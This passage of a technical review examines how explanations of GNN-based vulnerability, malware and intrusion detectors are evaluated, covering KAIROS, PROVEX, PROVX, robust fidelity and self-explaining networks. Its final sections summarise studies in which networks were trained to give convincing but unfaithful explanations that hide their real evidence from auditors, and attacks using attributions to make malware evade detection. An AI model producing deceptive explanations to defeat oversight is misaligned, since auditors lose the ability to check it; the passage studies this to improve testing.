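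Another test by He and colleagues avoids the second problem and gives better evidence for Illuminati than the 87.6%. It uses only graphs with the opposite verdict and finds the smallest selection of nodes that preserves that verdict. On programs that use memory after freeing it, Illuminati needed 8.3 nodes out of 20.0 on average, compared with 9.4 for PGExplainer. On null pointers it needed 1.4 out of 9.8, compared with 2.8. PGExplainer did better on memory freed twice, needing 5.9 nodes compared with 6.4 for Illuminati. Illuminati also needed slightly fewer nodes than PGExplainer on both kinds of contract.

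Two of He and colleagues' cases show that whether an explanation preserves the detector's verdict is separate from whether it locates the fault. In a program that used memory after freeing it, they judged that the explanation agreed with human knowledge, but when the detector received only that explanation as input, its probability of "vulnerable" fell from 0.980 to 0.014. In a program with a null pointer, the explanation preserved almost all of the original probability of 1.000, but it marked a harmless-looking condition instead of the line that dereferences the pointer. The safe version of the program had a different condition, so the detector could tell the two versions apart without recognising the fault.

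### Do the tests rank explainers in the same order?

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they scored the same explanations both ways. They applied five explainers to four GNN detectors, using Big-Vul and a synthetic dataset that labels triggering lines. On Big-Vul, randomly chosen nodes did well on the retention test, so Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on the removal test.

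The table shows one of their results, for IVDetect's detector on two kinds of synthetic fault. Each explainer selected five nodes.

| Explainer | Removal score | Triggering lines found | Fixing lines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.93 | 12% | 68% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.85 | 41% | 89% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.64 | 61% | 63% |
| GradCAM | 0.53 | 61% | 83% |
| PGExplainer | 0.45 | 49% | 66% |

DeepLIFT ranks first on the removal test but finds by far the fewest triggering lines. Ranking the five explainers by the removal test and by triggering lines found gives the same order for only two of the ten possible pairs. Ranking them by fixing lines found agrees with the removal test on six pairs, little better than the five expected by chance. Results on the other detectors and on Big-Vul also show little correlation between the removal test and the lines found. For ReVeal and Devign on Big-Vul, all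 five explainers find fewer fixing lines than random choice.

Retention tests also rank explainers differently from tests against patched lines, although this evidence comes from separate studies. PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer on retention in the Illuminati experiments and in two malware studies, but GNNExplainer beat PGExplainer on patched lines with all four of Chu and colleagues' detectors. Gradient methods had the best retention scores on malware, but GNNExplainer beat them on IVDetect's patches. The datasets and detectors also differ, so the difference in tests may not explain these reversals. Even so, the reversals make a retention score a poor basis for choosing an explainer to find vulnerable lines.

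Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the detectors. They deleted one to three randomly chosen nodes or tokens at a time. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the deletions that changed a "vulnerable" verdict touched no triggering or fixing line. Some of these are expected, because most lines are neither. In a function with 30 statements, four of them labelled, a random pair would miss the labelled ones 75% of the time. The result still shows that an explanation can score well on the removal test without including any labelled lines.

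They then retrained ReVeal on pairs of functions that differed mainly in the fixing lines. With five nodes selected, the share of fixing lines that GradCAM found rose from 37% to 64%, and the shares for GNN-LRP and DeepLIFT rose by 6 or 7 percentage points. GNNExplainer's share fell slightly, and PGExplainer's fell from 59% to 46%. So for three of the five explainers, part of the earlier mismatch came from what the detector had learned. All five explainers' removal scores fell after retraining, so anyone using only that test would have concluded that all the explanations had got worse.

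## Replays of recorded intrusions: explaining alerts about part of a system's activity

The detectors in the last two sections classify a finished piece of code, and the GNN's output is the final decision. Detectors that monitor a running computer often use a GNN to score each event in the provenance graph, then fixed rules to combine many scores into an alert about a stretch of activity. An explainer applied only to the GNN doesn't show how the rules turned those scores into an alert.

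Researchers mostly test these detectors on recordings. The best-known recordings come from exercises by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a red team (people playing the attackers) broke into computers that were also being used for ordinary browsing and email. A second team recorded everything the machines did. In a replay, the detector receives the recorded events in their original order, as if they were happening now.

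### How KAIROS turns events into an alert

Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Kairos*, describe a detector of this kind. (They are not the Cheng and colleagues who compared explainers with patched lines.) They train KAIROS only on normal activity, so it needs no examples of attacks. It works in four steps:

1. **Score each event.** The GNN receives the history and recent connections of the two nodes involved, but not the event itself, and predicts which of nine types the event will be, such as a read or a write. The score is the reconstruction error, $-\ln P(\text{type that occurred})$. A type with a predicted probability of 50% gives an error of 0.7, and one with 1% gives 4.6.
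2. **Find suspicious nodes.** KAIROS divides time into 15-minute windows. An event is anomalous if its error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's mean. A node is suspicious if it takes part in an anomalous event and is also rare in normal activity. The measure of rareness is $\ln(N/(N_v+1))$, where $N$ is the number of windows and $N_v$ the number that contain the node.
3. **Link windows.** A new window joins a queue if it shares a suspicious node with any window already there.
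4. **Score the queue.** A window's score is the mean error of its anomalous events, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. KAIROS raises an alert about the whole queue if the product exceeds a limit set on attack-free data.

The linking matters because every step of an intrusion can look nearly ordinary. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) argued that a detector can still find such an attack by considering the whole chain of actions.

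In an invented example, four windows each contain one anomalous event:

| Window | Event | Predicted probability of its type | Error | Suspicious nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Web server writes the file `/tmp/upd` | 5% | 3.0 | `/tmp/upd` |
| 11:15 | Process `upd` executes `/tmp/upd` | 8% | 2.5 | `/tmp/upd`, `upd` |
| 11:30 | `upd` reads the password file | 2% | 4.0 | `upd` |
| 11:45 | `upd` sends data to a new address | 14% | 2.0 | `upd`, the address |

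The web server and the password file appear in most normal windows, so they aren't rare enough to be suspicious. Suppose the limit is 40. The queue's score rises from 3 to 7.5, then 30, then 60, so the fourth window triggers the alert. No three of the events would be enough to trigger it.

If one event had not happened and the other errors had stayed the same, these scores would remain:

| Event removed | Windows still linked | Highest queue score |
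|---|---|---|
| Write | 11:15, 11:30, 11:45 | 20 |
| Execute | 11:30, 11:45 | 8 |
| Read | 11:00, 11:15, 11:45 | 15 |
| Send | 11:00, 11:15, 11:30 | 30 |

The execution is the third most surprising event, but removing it lowers the score most. It is the only event that involves both the file and the process, so without it the 11:00 window has nothing in common with the later ones.

An explanation of this alert has to include all four events, the two nodes that link them, and the fact that those nodes were rare on earlier, normal days. If half of all normal windows contained a file called `/tmp/upd`, the 11:00 window might not join the queue, leaving the score at 20. The explanation must also show that KAIROS multiplies the window scores and compares the result with 40. Even an accurate list of surprising events would leave out most of this information.

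### The flagged activity, the attack and the reason

KAIROS provides a graph of the suspected attack with each alert, but this graph is not an explanation of why it raised the alert. After raising the alert, KAIROS merges repeated events, keeps the anomalous ones, and looks for groups of nodes with many high-error events between them. On the recording from CADETS, a system that logs activity on a FreeBSD server, this reduced 115,712 events to a graph with 18 nodes and 26 edges.

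KAIROS flagged the 115,712 events and then built the small graph, whose 26 edges describe what the attacker probably did. The graph uses the same error scores as the alert, but neither the events nor the graph gives the reason for the alert. The graph's edges don't show which nodes linked the windows or why the errors were high.

The reason for an alert can include activity that wasn't part of the attack and leave out activity that was. In another DARPA recording, the attacker took over the Firefox browser, which then communicated with two malicious addresses. These connections were part of the attack, but KAIROS left them out of its account because their errors were low, as browsers contact new addresses all the time.

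In a 2019 recording, the attacker broke in through a web server and then stopped using it. The server went back to answering ordinary requests, but its events still had high errors because KAIROS keeps a vector summarising each node's past. Cheng and colleagues first counted nine windows in this recording as false alarms and seven as correct. They then argued that a compromised server should remain suspect, and counted all sixteen as correct. This relabelling alone raised precision from 44% to 100%.

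### PROVEX

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explainers to KAIROS because its attack graph doesn't show why the model found the events anomalous. For each window of an alert, PROVEX runs GraphMask on each of the 25 events with the highest errors and combines the results into a ranking of the window's edges. It then selects up to 20 nodes with the highest total error and explains their events with GNNExplainer and a new method, VA-TGExplainer.

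GraphMask learns which edges are unnecessary for a GNN's prediction. The simplified version in PROVEX gives each edge near an event an adjustable weight and looks for a small set of edges that leaves the event's error unchanged. It adjusts the weights 200 times per event.

VA-TGExplainer is a temporal explainer, meaning one for GNNs that process events in time order. It learns a range of possible weights for each edge, where GNNExplainer settles on one:

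$$m_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(\mu_{ij} + \sigma_{ij}\,\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\mu_{ij}$ sets the typical weight and $\sigma_{ij}$ sets the uncertainty. With $\mu = 1$, the typical weight is 0.73. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, most draws fall between 0.62 and 0.82, but if $\sigma$ is 2, most fall between 0.27 and 0.95. This is useful when either of two edges would be enough, because both can then receive a middling weight. However, PROVEX doesn't yet include the uncertainty in the analyst's report.

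The training also pulls every $\mu$ towards 0 and every $\sigma$ towards 1. An edge with no effect on the event therefore drifts towards a weight of 0.5, unless a separate penalty on large explanations lowers it. Dhanuka and Rastogi interpret weights from 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate contributions. The method sometimes gave many edges weights in this range, which they attribute to the event being complex, but the pull towards 0.5 may have contributed.

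They tested PROVEX on one attack, which took place on the CADETS server on 6 April 2018. The alert covered five windows, from 11:00 to 12:15. GraphMask ranked highest the edge from the web server nginx to a command shell, followed by the shell's link to a file called `/tmp/lib.so` and its connection to an outside address. They then removed single edges and ran the detector again:

| Edge removed | GraphMask weight | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
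|---|---|---|---|
| Web server to shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell to `/tmp/lib.so` | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell to outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service to log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduler to temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

This is the best evidence for PROVEX because it concerns the alert directly. Dhanuka and Rastogi also say that the explanations agree with the documented attack. The explanations do match it in outline, since the attacker got a shell through nginx. But Cheng and colleagues' description of the same attack names other files and addresses, such as `/tmp/vUgefal`, the program that the attacker downloaded and ran. Both sets of details may be parts of the attack, but a careful check would compare each highlighted event with the attack record.

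### Does PROVEX explain the alert?

All three explainers in PROVEX explain the error of a single event. The window ranking from GraphMask combines up to 25 of these explanations, but it leaves out the rareness test, the links between windows, and the multiplication of the windows' scores. In the example with four events, GraphMask might show that reading the password file was surprising because of how the process had started, but it wouldn't show that the execution joined the windows.

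The 25 events are also a tiny fraction of the events KAIROS counts. Dhanuka and Rastogi report that 10,833 of 118,635 events had errors above the threshold of 5.016. If these come from the alert's five windows, each window has about 2,170 anomalous events on average, and PROVEX explains roughly the top 1% of them. If the anomalous events in a window have an average error of 6 and the top 25 average 12, deleting all 25 would lower the window's score from 6 to about 5.93, which would hardly affect the alert.

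That makes the 78% drop from removing one edge puzzling. The edge may represent several events, and removing it can change the errors of later events by changing the nodes' histories. But a window's score is the mean of the errors above its threshold, so it can't fall below that threshold. For the score to drop 78%, the threshold would have to fall sharply, along with most errors in the window. It seems more likely that the test measured something else, perhaps the errors of selected events. Dhanuka and Rastogi don't define the score they used, and they describe queue scores as sums, whereas KAIROS computes them as products.

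GNNExplainer and VA-TGExplainer have a more basic problem. GNNExplainer searches for edges that keep the probability of a chosen label high, and PROVEX sets that label to the type of event that really occurred. VA-TGExplainer has the same target. But an event is anomalous because the model gave its real type a low probability, so raising that probability makes the event look normal. When `upd` read the password file, for example, the model gave a read a probability of 2%. A mask that raised this to 60% would score well under both methods, although it would reduce the error to only 0.5 and leave nothing to explain. As the methods are described, only GraphMask searches for the context that makes an event surprising.

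The published fidelity figures don't settle the matter. For GNNExplainer alone, Dhanuka and Rastogi report a "comprehensiveness" of 0.82 and a "sufficiency" of 0.15. They define these as the removal and retention scores used earlier in this report, which would make both results good. But an event with an error above 5.016 had a probability below 0.7%, so removing edges can't lower that probability by 0.82. The figures must come partly from ordinary events or measure something other than the probability of the event's real type. Elsewhere in the paper, comprehensiveness is a drop in the anomaly score, and a high sufficiency is good, which would make 0.15 a poor result. The paper doesn't compare these results with those for randomly chosen edges.

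PROVEX's explanations may also miss the effects of a node's earlier activity. PROVEX stores each event's surroundings with the node vectors that KAIROS had computed by then, and the masks act on the edges, so hiding an edge from an hour ago doesn't appear to undo its effect on those vectors. For the web server that was compromised and then served ordinary requests, the explanation could miss the break-in that caused the high errors.

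GraphMask takes 1 to 2 seconds to explain an event, GNNExplainer takes 2 to 3, and VA-TGExplainer takes 3 to 5. Running all three in sequence on 25 events would take two and a half to four minutes per window. That is slow for an analyst who wants an explanation along with the alert, but acceptable for an investigation that may take hours.

### Finding the events to block

In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) present PROVX, which is meant to give analysts a short list of events to block and is unrelated to PROVEX. They divide the provenance graph into subgraphs and train a GNN to classify each one as harmless or malicious. The GNN's output is the verdict on the subgraph, with no linking or multiplication afterwards, so an explainer can be applied directly to that verdict.

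PROVX searches for the smallest set of edges whose removal makes the GNN classify the subgraph as harmless. Its main objective is similar to that of CFExplainer, the counterfactual method for vulnerable code. Late in the search, an additional term keeps weights that are already near 0 or 1 in place. In one example, three trial removals of different edges did not change the classification, but a fourth did by cutting both a malicious browser extension's access to a shell and its launch of a second program.

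The table shows the results for the most accurate of their three detectors on three recordings from 2018 and on OpTC, a later DARPA recording of Windows computers:

| Recording | Edges selected | Selected edges labelled as attack | Labelled attack edges found | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 30 | 98% | 31% | 49% |
| THEIA | 30 | 94% | 29% | 46% |
| TRACE | 30 | 95% | 33% | 58% |
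| OpTC | 10 | 13% | 70% | 77% |

On OpTC, the selected edges changed the most verdicts but were the least likely to belong to the attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that these edges affect the model's decision even though experts had not marked them as steps in the attack. Vulnerable code showed the same mismatch between what the model relied on and the real fault.

The 98% on CADETS should also be treated with some caution. The labels come from earlier studies, including one on the detector ThreaTrace. According to Cheng and colleagues, ThreaTrace's labels include nodes up to two steps from the documented attack, even if they had no part in it. With labels that broad, random edges might also score well, but Wu and colleagues don't report a random baseline. On OpTC, PROVX was barely ahead of GNNExplainer, which found 70% of the attack edges, and 12% of GNNExplainer's selections were correct.

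PROVX changed 46% of the verdicts on average across three detectors and four recordings. Even this figure may overstate the role of the edges, because the test also blanks the features of every node at their ends, which can be as many as 60 nodes for 30 edges.

A changed verdict doesn't mean the attack would have failed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that an analyst review the list before blocking anything. Blocking an edge in a log means taking an action on a computer, such as stopping a process, and stopping the web server might do more damage than the attacker would.

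### Attack paths and imitations of the detector

*ORTHRUS*, by Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), aims to give a better account of the attack. They use "quality of attribution" to mean how little work an analyst needs to trace an attack's causes and consequences and to dismiss false alarms. ORTHRUS flags individual nodes, then follows the dependencies between them to reconstruct the attacker's path. It cut the number of nodes to inspect by several orders of magnitude compared with five other detectors. For someone who has to contain an attack, this account may be more useful than an explanation of why the model raised the alert, but it doesn't help much in checking whether the detector learned a spurious pattern.

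ProvExplainer addresses the model's reasons by training a decision tree, a series of simple questions, to imitate a GNN that classifies whole provenance graphs (*Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features*, Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023). The questions are about small patterns in the graph, so an analyst can read them. However, the tree may agree with the GNN on the recorded examples while relying on different evidence, and it can use only patterns defined in advance. The method also doesn't cover detectors that make the final decision in a separate step, which would exclude KAIROS.

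Such separate steps are becoming more elaborate. PROVFUSION, the detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), computes several anomaly scores and combines them by voting. An explanation of its alerts would have to show how each score counted in the vote and what produced the score.

### What a replay says about live use

With a replayed intrusion, researchers can check a highlighted event against the attackers' own record of what they did, and different teams can compare methods on the same data. Malware researchers rarely have such a record or a shared dataset.

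The recordings are short, though. For CADETS, Cheng and colleagues tested KAIROS on 179 windows, which cover just under two days. It flagged all four attack windows and one harmless one. If the windows are independent, one false alarm in that time is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every ten weeks to three a day. That range is too wide to predict how many false alarms a company with a thousand computers would get.

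Two days also contain little new software. In another recording, KAIROS raised false alarms about a screenshot program because it hadn't run during training. After retraining on the first day's false alarms, KAIROS raised none on the next test day, compared with two without retraining. Over a year of software updates, such false alarms would keep occurring, and many explanations would be about harmless new activity. PROVEX's single recording included a few of these false alarms. Its explanations correctly showed that the events were unusual, which could help an analyst dismiss the alert or could make a false alarm seem more justified.

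A recording also can't show how an attacker would respond to being blocked. Removing an edge from it shows how the detector's output changes, but a real attacker whose program failed to start might try another way in. So a replay can test whether PROVX finds edges the model depends on, but not whether blocking the activity they represent stops an intrusion.

Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, conclude that today's provenance-based detectors are "nowhere near ready for real-world use", despite near-perfect published scores. They blame evaluations that reward those scores even though the alerts contain tens of thousands of nodes or events. Explainers could make such alerts usable, but nobody has measured whether these explainers do. Dhanuka and Rastogi relied on their own judgement and feedback from peers, and Wu and colleagues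 used the number of items an analyst would have to read to estimate the work saved.

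## Stress tests: altered graphs, repeated runs and adversaries

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from retention and removal tests, which run a detector on part of a graph. The detector was trained on whole graphs, so its output on a fragment of ten blocks may mean little. If the verdict changes, the fragment may lack the evidence for the original verdict, or it may only be unlike anything in the training data.

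### When the fragment is the problem

Take an invented detector whose training programs all had at least 40 jumps. It gives anything smaller a 0.05 probability of being malicious. It gives larger programs 0.95 if they contain a certain route of four jumps, and 0.10 if they don't. The program to explain has 100 jumps, including the route, so the route is the right explanation. The table compares it with two wrong ones:

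| Score | The route | 4 ordinary jumps | 70 ordinary jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (lower is better) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Removal (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Robust retention (lower is better) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Robust removal (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The 70 ordinary jumps score better than the route on both of the usual tests, even though they include none of it. There are enough of them to look like a program, and deleting them leaves only 30 jumps, which the detector classifies as harmless because there are so few. Comparing only explanations of equal size would exclude the set of 70, but the route would still score no better than four ordinary jumps on the retention test.

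Real models can behave the same way. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues compared the known explanation for a molecule in MUTAG with a deliberately wrong one. The wrong one scored better on both tests, with 0.70 against 0.62 for removal, where higher is better, and −0.03 against 0.63 for retention, where lower is better.

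Their repair, robust fidelity, makes smaller changes. Let $E_\alpha(H)$ be a random selection that includes each edge of $H$ with probability $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{robust removal} = f(G)_y - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G - E_{\alpha_1}(G^{m}))_y\big]$$

$$\text{robust retention} = f(G)_y - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G^{m} + E_{\alpha_2}(G^{1-m}))_y\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random selections. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the usual scores. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, so robust removal deletes about a tenth of the explanation, and robust retention keeps the explanation and about nine tenths of everything else.

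In the invented program, all four jumps of the route survive robust removal with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66. The average output is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.66, which gives a score of 0.29. Both robust scores now favour the route, because the altered programs are never small enough to make the detector's output unreliable.

To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues took graphs with known explanations, damaged those explanations to varying degrees, and compared the scores with the amount of damage. For a standard GNN on MUTAG, the rank correlation with damage was −0.19 for the removal score, where −1 is ideal, and −0.28 for the retention score, where +1 is ideal. Both robust scores reached their ideal values. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, the robust scores were almost perfect in seven, but in the eighth they ranked the explanations backwards, as the usual scores did. Zheng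 and colleagues suggest that the model in the eighth combination generalised poorly, although its test accuracy was 97%.

Zheng and colleagues also give a mathematical counterexample. The class depends on a ring through all the nodes, and the classifier rejects graphs with unusually few edges. The ring alone is a perfect explanation but has too few edges, so its removal score minus its retention score is 0. They calculate that a random selection of more than about half the edges can score higher. This seems to be a mistake, because such a selection would usually break the ring and also score 0. The example still shows that the usual scores can fail to distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

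Robust fidelity took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the usual scores, with 50 random selections per graph. On MUTAG, the time rose from 57 to 302 seconds for one model. The method also requires choosing $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. On one dataset, robust removal gave better scores to worse explanations once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2, an error that can't be detected without known explanations.

The method doesn't solve every problem with the usual scores. Each of the password stealer's two routes would still get a robust removal score of 0, because the other preserves the verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs and molecules, and programs may be harder. Deleting a random tenth of a program's jumps barely changes its size, but no compiler would produce the resulting graph.

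*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explainers, uses a different repair called RDT-fidelity. It replaces the features outside the explanation with random values $Z$ and measures how often the verdict stays the same:

$$\Pr_Z\big[f(M \odot X + (1-M) \odot Z) = f(X)\big]$$

Here $X$ holds the node features and $M$ marks the selected ones. For a program, this could mean giving the unselected blocks the instruction counts of other blocks. The jumps between blocks stay in place, so the score can't measure whether they mattered. A third approach, GInX-Eval, fine-tunes the model on cut-down graphs. This makes the model familiar with such graphs, but the test then evaluates the fine-tuned model instead of the detector that gave the verdict.

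### When the planted answer is wrong

Zheng and colleagues assume that an accurate model relies on the planted pattern. Faber and colleagues (2021) criticise this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, they identify several pitfalls, which amount to three conditions for a fair benchmark:

- **Every class needs its own evidence.** If the model can treat one class as the default, it has no reason to look for that class's pattern, and no explainer should find it.
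- **The answer must not be trivial.** A method that ignores the model, for example by selecting the nearest neighbours, should do badly.
- **The model must solve the task well and in the intended way.** Otherwise a poor score may be the model's fault.

One of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, BA-2motifs, doesn't guarantee the first condition. Half of its 1,000 graphs contain a five-node "house" and the other half a five-node ring, so a model could look only for houses and classify every other graph as a ring. MUTAG may not meet the third condition, since the two models were only 81% and 82% accurate on test data. The near-perfect correlations for robust fidelity therefore measure agreement with the planted answers, which the models may not have used in every case.

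Faber and colleagues offer three artificial benchmarks instead, called infection, community and saturation.

A model that uses the planted pattern may not need all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside a house often led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower for omitting edges the model didn't need. The paper proposes searching for the smallest sufficient pattern for each trained model and using that as the reference. This fits the reference to the model, but the search is itself a retention-type explainer, so it would favour explainers that work the same way.

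Security references have similar weaknesses. "Harmless" is usually a default class, so a malware benchmark can meet the first condition only for malicious programs. The vulnerability detectors that Chu and colleagues explained performed too poorly for us to assume they had learned to recognise the faulty lines.

### Repeated runs, retraining and harmless edits

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists four things security work needs from an explanation: fidelity, stability (repeated runs give similar explanations), robustness (small disturbances don't change the explanation much) and efficiency. It argues that operators need good reasons before acting on an alert because mistakes have serious consequences.

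DeepAID explains detectors that learn only from normal activity. It searches for a normal example to compare with the flagged one and presents the most important differences as the explanation. Han and colleagues applied it to three detectors, one of which looks for intruders in graphs of logins, although that detector uses an older embedding method instead of a GNN. In their table rating six explainers, four fail on both stability and efficiency. DeepAID passes every criterion, but its own developers did the rating.

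*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) measured the stability of GNN explainers by running each five times on the same predictions. On Tree-Grid, the average distance between the top six edges from different runs was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. If the distance counts edges that appear in only one of the two selections, about two of GNNExplainer's six edges changed from one run to another. An extra training objective that aligns the vectors computed from the explanation with those from the original graph reduced the distances to 2.13 and 0.13.

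Explanations can differ between runs without either being wrong. For the password stealer, GNNExplainer can return either of two routes that share no edges, and each is sufficient for the verdict. Consistent results also don't show that an explainer is useful, since one that always marked the first block of any program would be stable too. Rerunning the explainer is still worthwhile because it may reveal both routes.

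Random seeds also affect published comparisons. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) proposes a random-search method, and each of its main curves comes from a single run. An appendix repeats the runs on 20 graphs per dataset, with three seeds according to the text and five according to the table captions. The paper advises treating the resulting spread as only an order of magnitude. Small differences between explainers may therefore be noise.

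There is little evidence from cybersecurity on how retraining a detector changes its explanations. MalwareExpert's explanation of WannaCry matched the analysts' annotations much better after retraining, but probably because ransomware had been added to the training data. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers would have to train one detector several times on the same programs and compare the highlighted blocks.

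Another test is to make harmless edits, such as renaming a function or reordering independent statements, and check that the explanation stays the same. Cao and colleagues warn that small disturbances can easily alter explanations of vulnerability detectors, and they built Coca partly for this reason. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* includes a consistency test, but it doesn't establish whether explanations of malware detectors stay the same under harmless edits, because it compares scores rather than the highlighted code and its edits could break the program.

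Explanations are less robust to deliberate changes. He, Mishne and two co-authors cite earlier findings that GNN explanations are fragile under attack and that, on some datasets, explainers barely beat a random choice of edges. An analyst therefore can't assume that the highlighted code in a malicious file is the code its author most wanted to hide.

### Networks that select their own explanation

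Self-explaining networks seem to avoid the problem of approximating a finished model. An extractor $e$ first selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ gives the verdict from that selection alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The selection can be unfaithful even though the classifier receives nothing else, because the extractor reads the whole graph and can encode the answer in what it selects. Suppose every program has a start block and an end block. An extractor that recognises a decoding loop could select the start block for malicious programs and the end block for harmless ones. The classifier could then get every verdict right by learning that "start" means malicious, and the analyst would never see the loop.

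*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a scheme can reach the lowest possible error in five existing designs, including GSAT. The proof assumes that a fixed rule determines the labels, the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices, and every graph contains a suitable node for each class.

They then deliberately trained three designs to behave this way by rewarding them for selecting irrelevant nodes that matched the class. The datasets were MUTAG, images of digits, film-review sentences, and an artificial set called RBGV. In RBGV, the class depends on whether a graph has more red or blue nodes, and every graph contains one green and one violet node. In eleven of the twelve combinations of design and dataset, the networks gave the planted explanations with an F1 score of at least 92%. Accuracy never fell by more than two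 percentage points.

Azzolin and colleagues used these networks to test the tests. Each test could make up to 50 changes to a graph, and a good one should reject nearly all of the explanations. For one of the designs, SMGNN, the rejection rates were:

| Dataset | Retention | Removal | Robust retention | Robust removal | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12% | 20% | 0% | not applicable | 48% |
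| Digits | 88% | 58% | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 59% | 5% | 72% | 65% | 96% |
| Film reviews | 8% | 44% | 4% | not applicable | 54% |

Robust retention did well on digits and molecules but missed every false explanation in RBGV, because it deletes only edges and the network was counting coloured nodes. The ordinary retention test has a different weakness. If it keeps only the end block of a harmless program, the extractor finds no decoding loop, selects the end block again and gives the same verdict, so the explanation passes the test.

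The last column is Azzolin and colleagues' own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the graph, and looks for the largest change in the output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. If $R$ is sufficient, no addition should change the verdict. In the program example, adding everything except the decoding loop to the start block would change the verdict from "malicious" to "harmless" and expose the trick.

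A program with many blocks has too many possible additions to try them all. On RBGV, a larger budget raised the share of false explanations that EST rejected from about 50% to about 65%, so many still passed. The test can also reject a sound explanation if one of the altered graphs is too strange for the model. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a misleading explanation. EST can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that contains everything necessary.

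False explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation, in networks that the researchers had tuned to give short explanations. On RBGV, SMGNN was 99% accurate while highlighting green and violet nodes, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations. On MUTAG, EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations and 75% of SMGNN's. Across training runs, the ordinary retention test rejected an average of 54% of SMGNN's explanations on RBGV, with a standard deviation of 45 points.

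A short explanation can be unfaithful even without a hidden code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks the smallest subgraph that is enough to determine the class has zero faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to include all the causes of a prediction, and the smallest one may include only one of several. For the password stealer, such an explanation would show one route and omit the other.

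Self-explaining networks don't always fail. In Azzolin and colleagues' tests, GSAT picked out the digits in the images, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations. SMGNN highlighted emotional words in film reviews, with a rejection rate of 4%. GSAT's rate on the reviews was 0%, but only because it selected the entire graph.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran self-explaining networks on their own explanations and found that the selected edges often changed. On BA-2motifs, however, the edges that changed were mostly unimportant. They argue that the networks recognise the important edges directly, while the scores of many other edges depend on the surrounding edges and shift when those change.

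They use the shifts to correct the explanation. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first run and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\; \left(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\right) m^{(1)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets 0.4, while one that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and moves ahead. The correction needs no training and adds about 4% to 6% to the computing time. Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several designs and datasets.

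This removes noise with little computation, but it doesn't answer Azzolin and colleagues' objection, because a code can also be stable. For example, the end block of a harmless program would keep its high score in both runs. The correction also depends on sensible training. When Tai and colleagues trained one network with strong pressure towards short explanations, even its important edges became unstable, and its accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

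In their 2025 survey, Shokouhinejad and colleagues list GSAT and several other self-explaining networks as "not recommended" for malware detection, although they recommend GNN-LRP, which explains a model after training. A detector that has to choose its evidence before making a prediction would be attractive for security work, but that choice needs the same checks as any other explanation.

### Who should see the explanations

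*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) shows that attributions can also help an attacker alter malware so that a detector misses it. This is a reason to limit detailed explanations to people who need them, such as the analysts who investigate alerts and the engineers who maintain the detector. Someone who uploads a file to a public scanning service usually needs only the verdict and the name of the malware family. A developer whose harmless program triggers an alarm needs more, but a human reviewer could handle the appeal without publishing scores for every block.

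Keeping explanations secret protects less when the detector itself is public, because anyone can then run an explainer on it. Secrecy also makes independent checks harder. Azzolin and colleagues manipulated networks to show that a company that controls training could supply convincing explanations that hide what its detector uses, with almost no loss of accuracy. An outside auditor would therefore need permission to run the detector confidentially on altered programs, not just a file of explanations chosen by the company.
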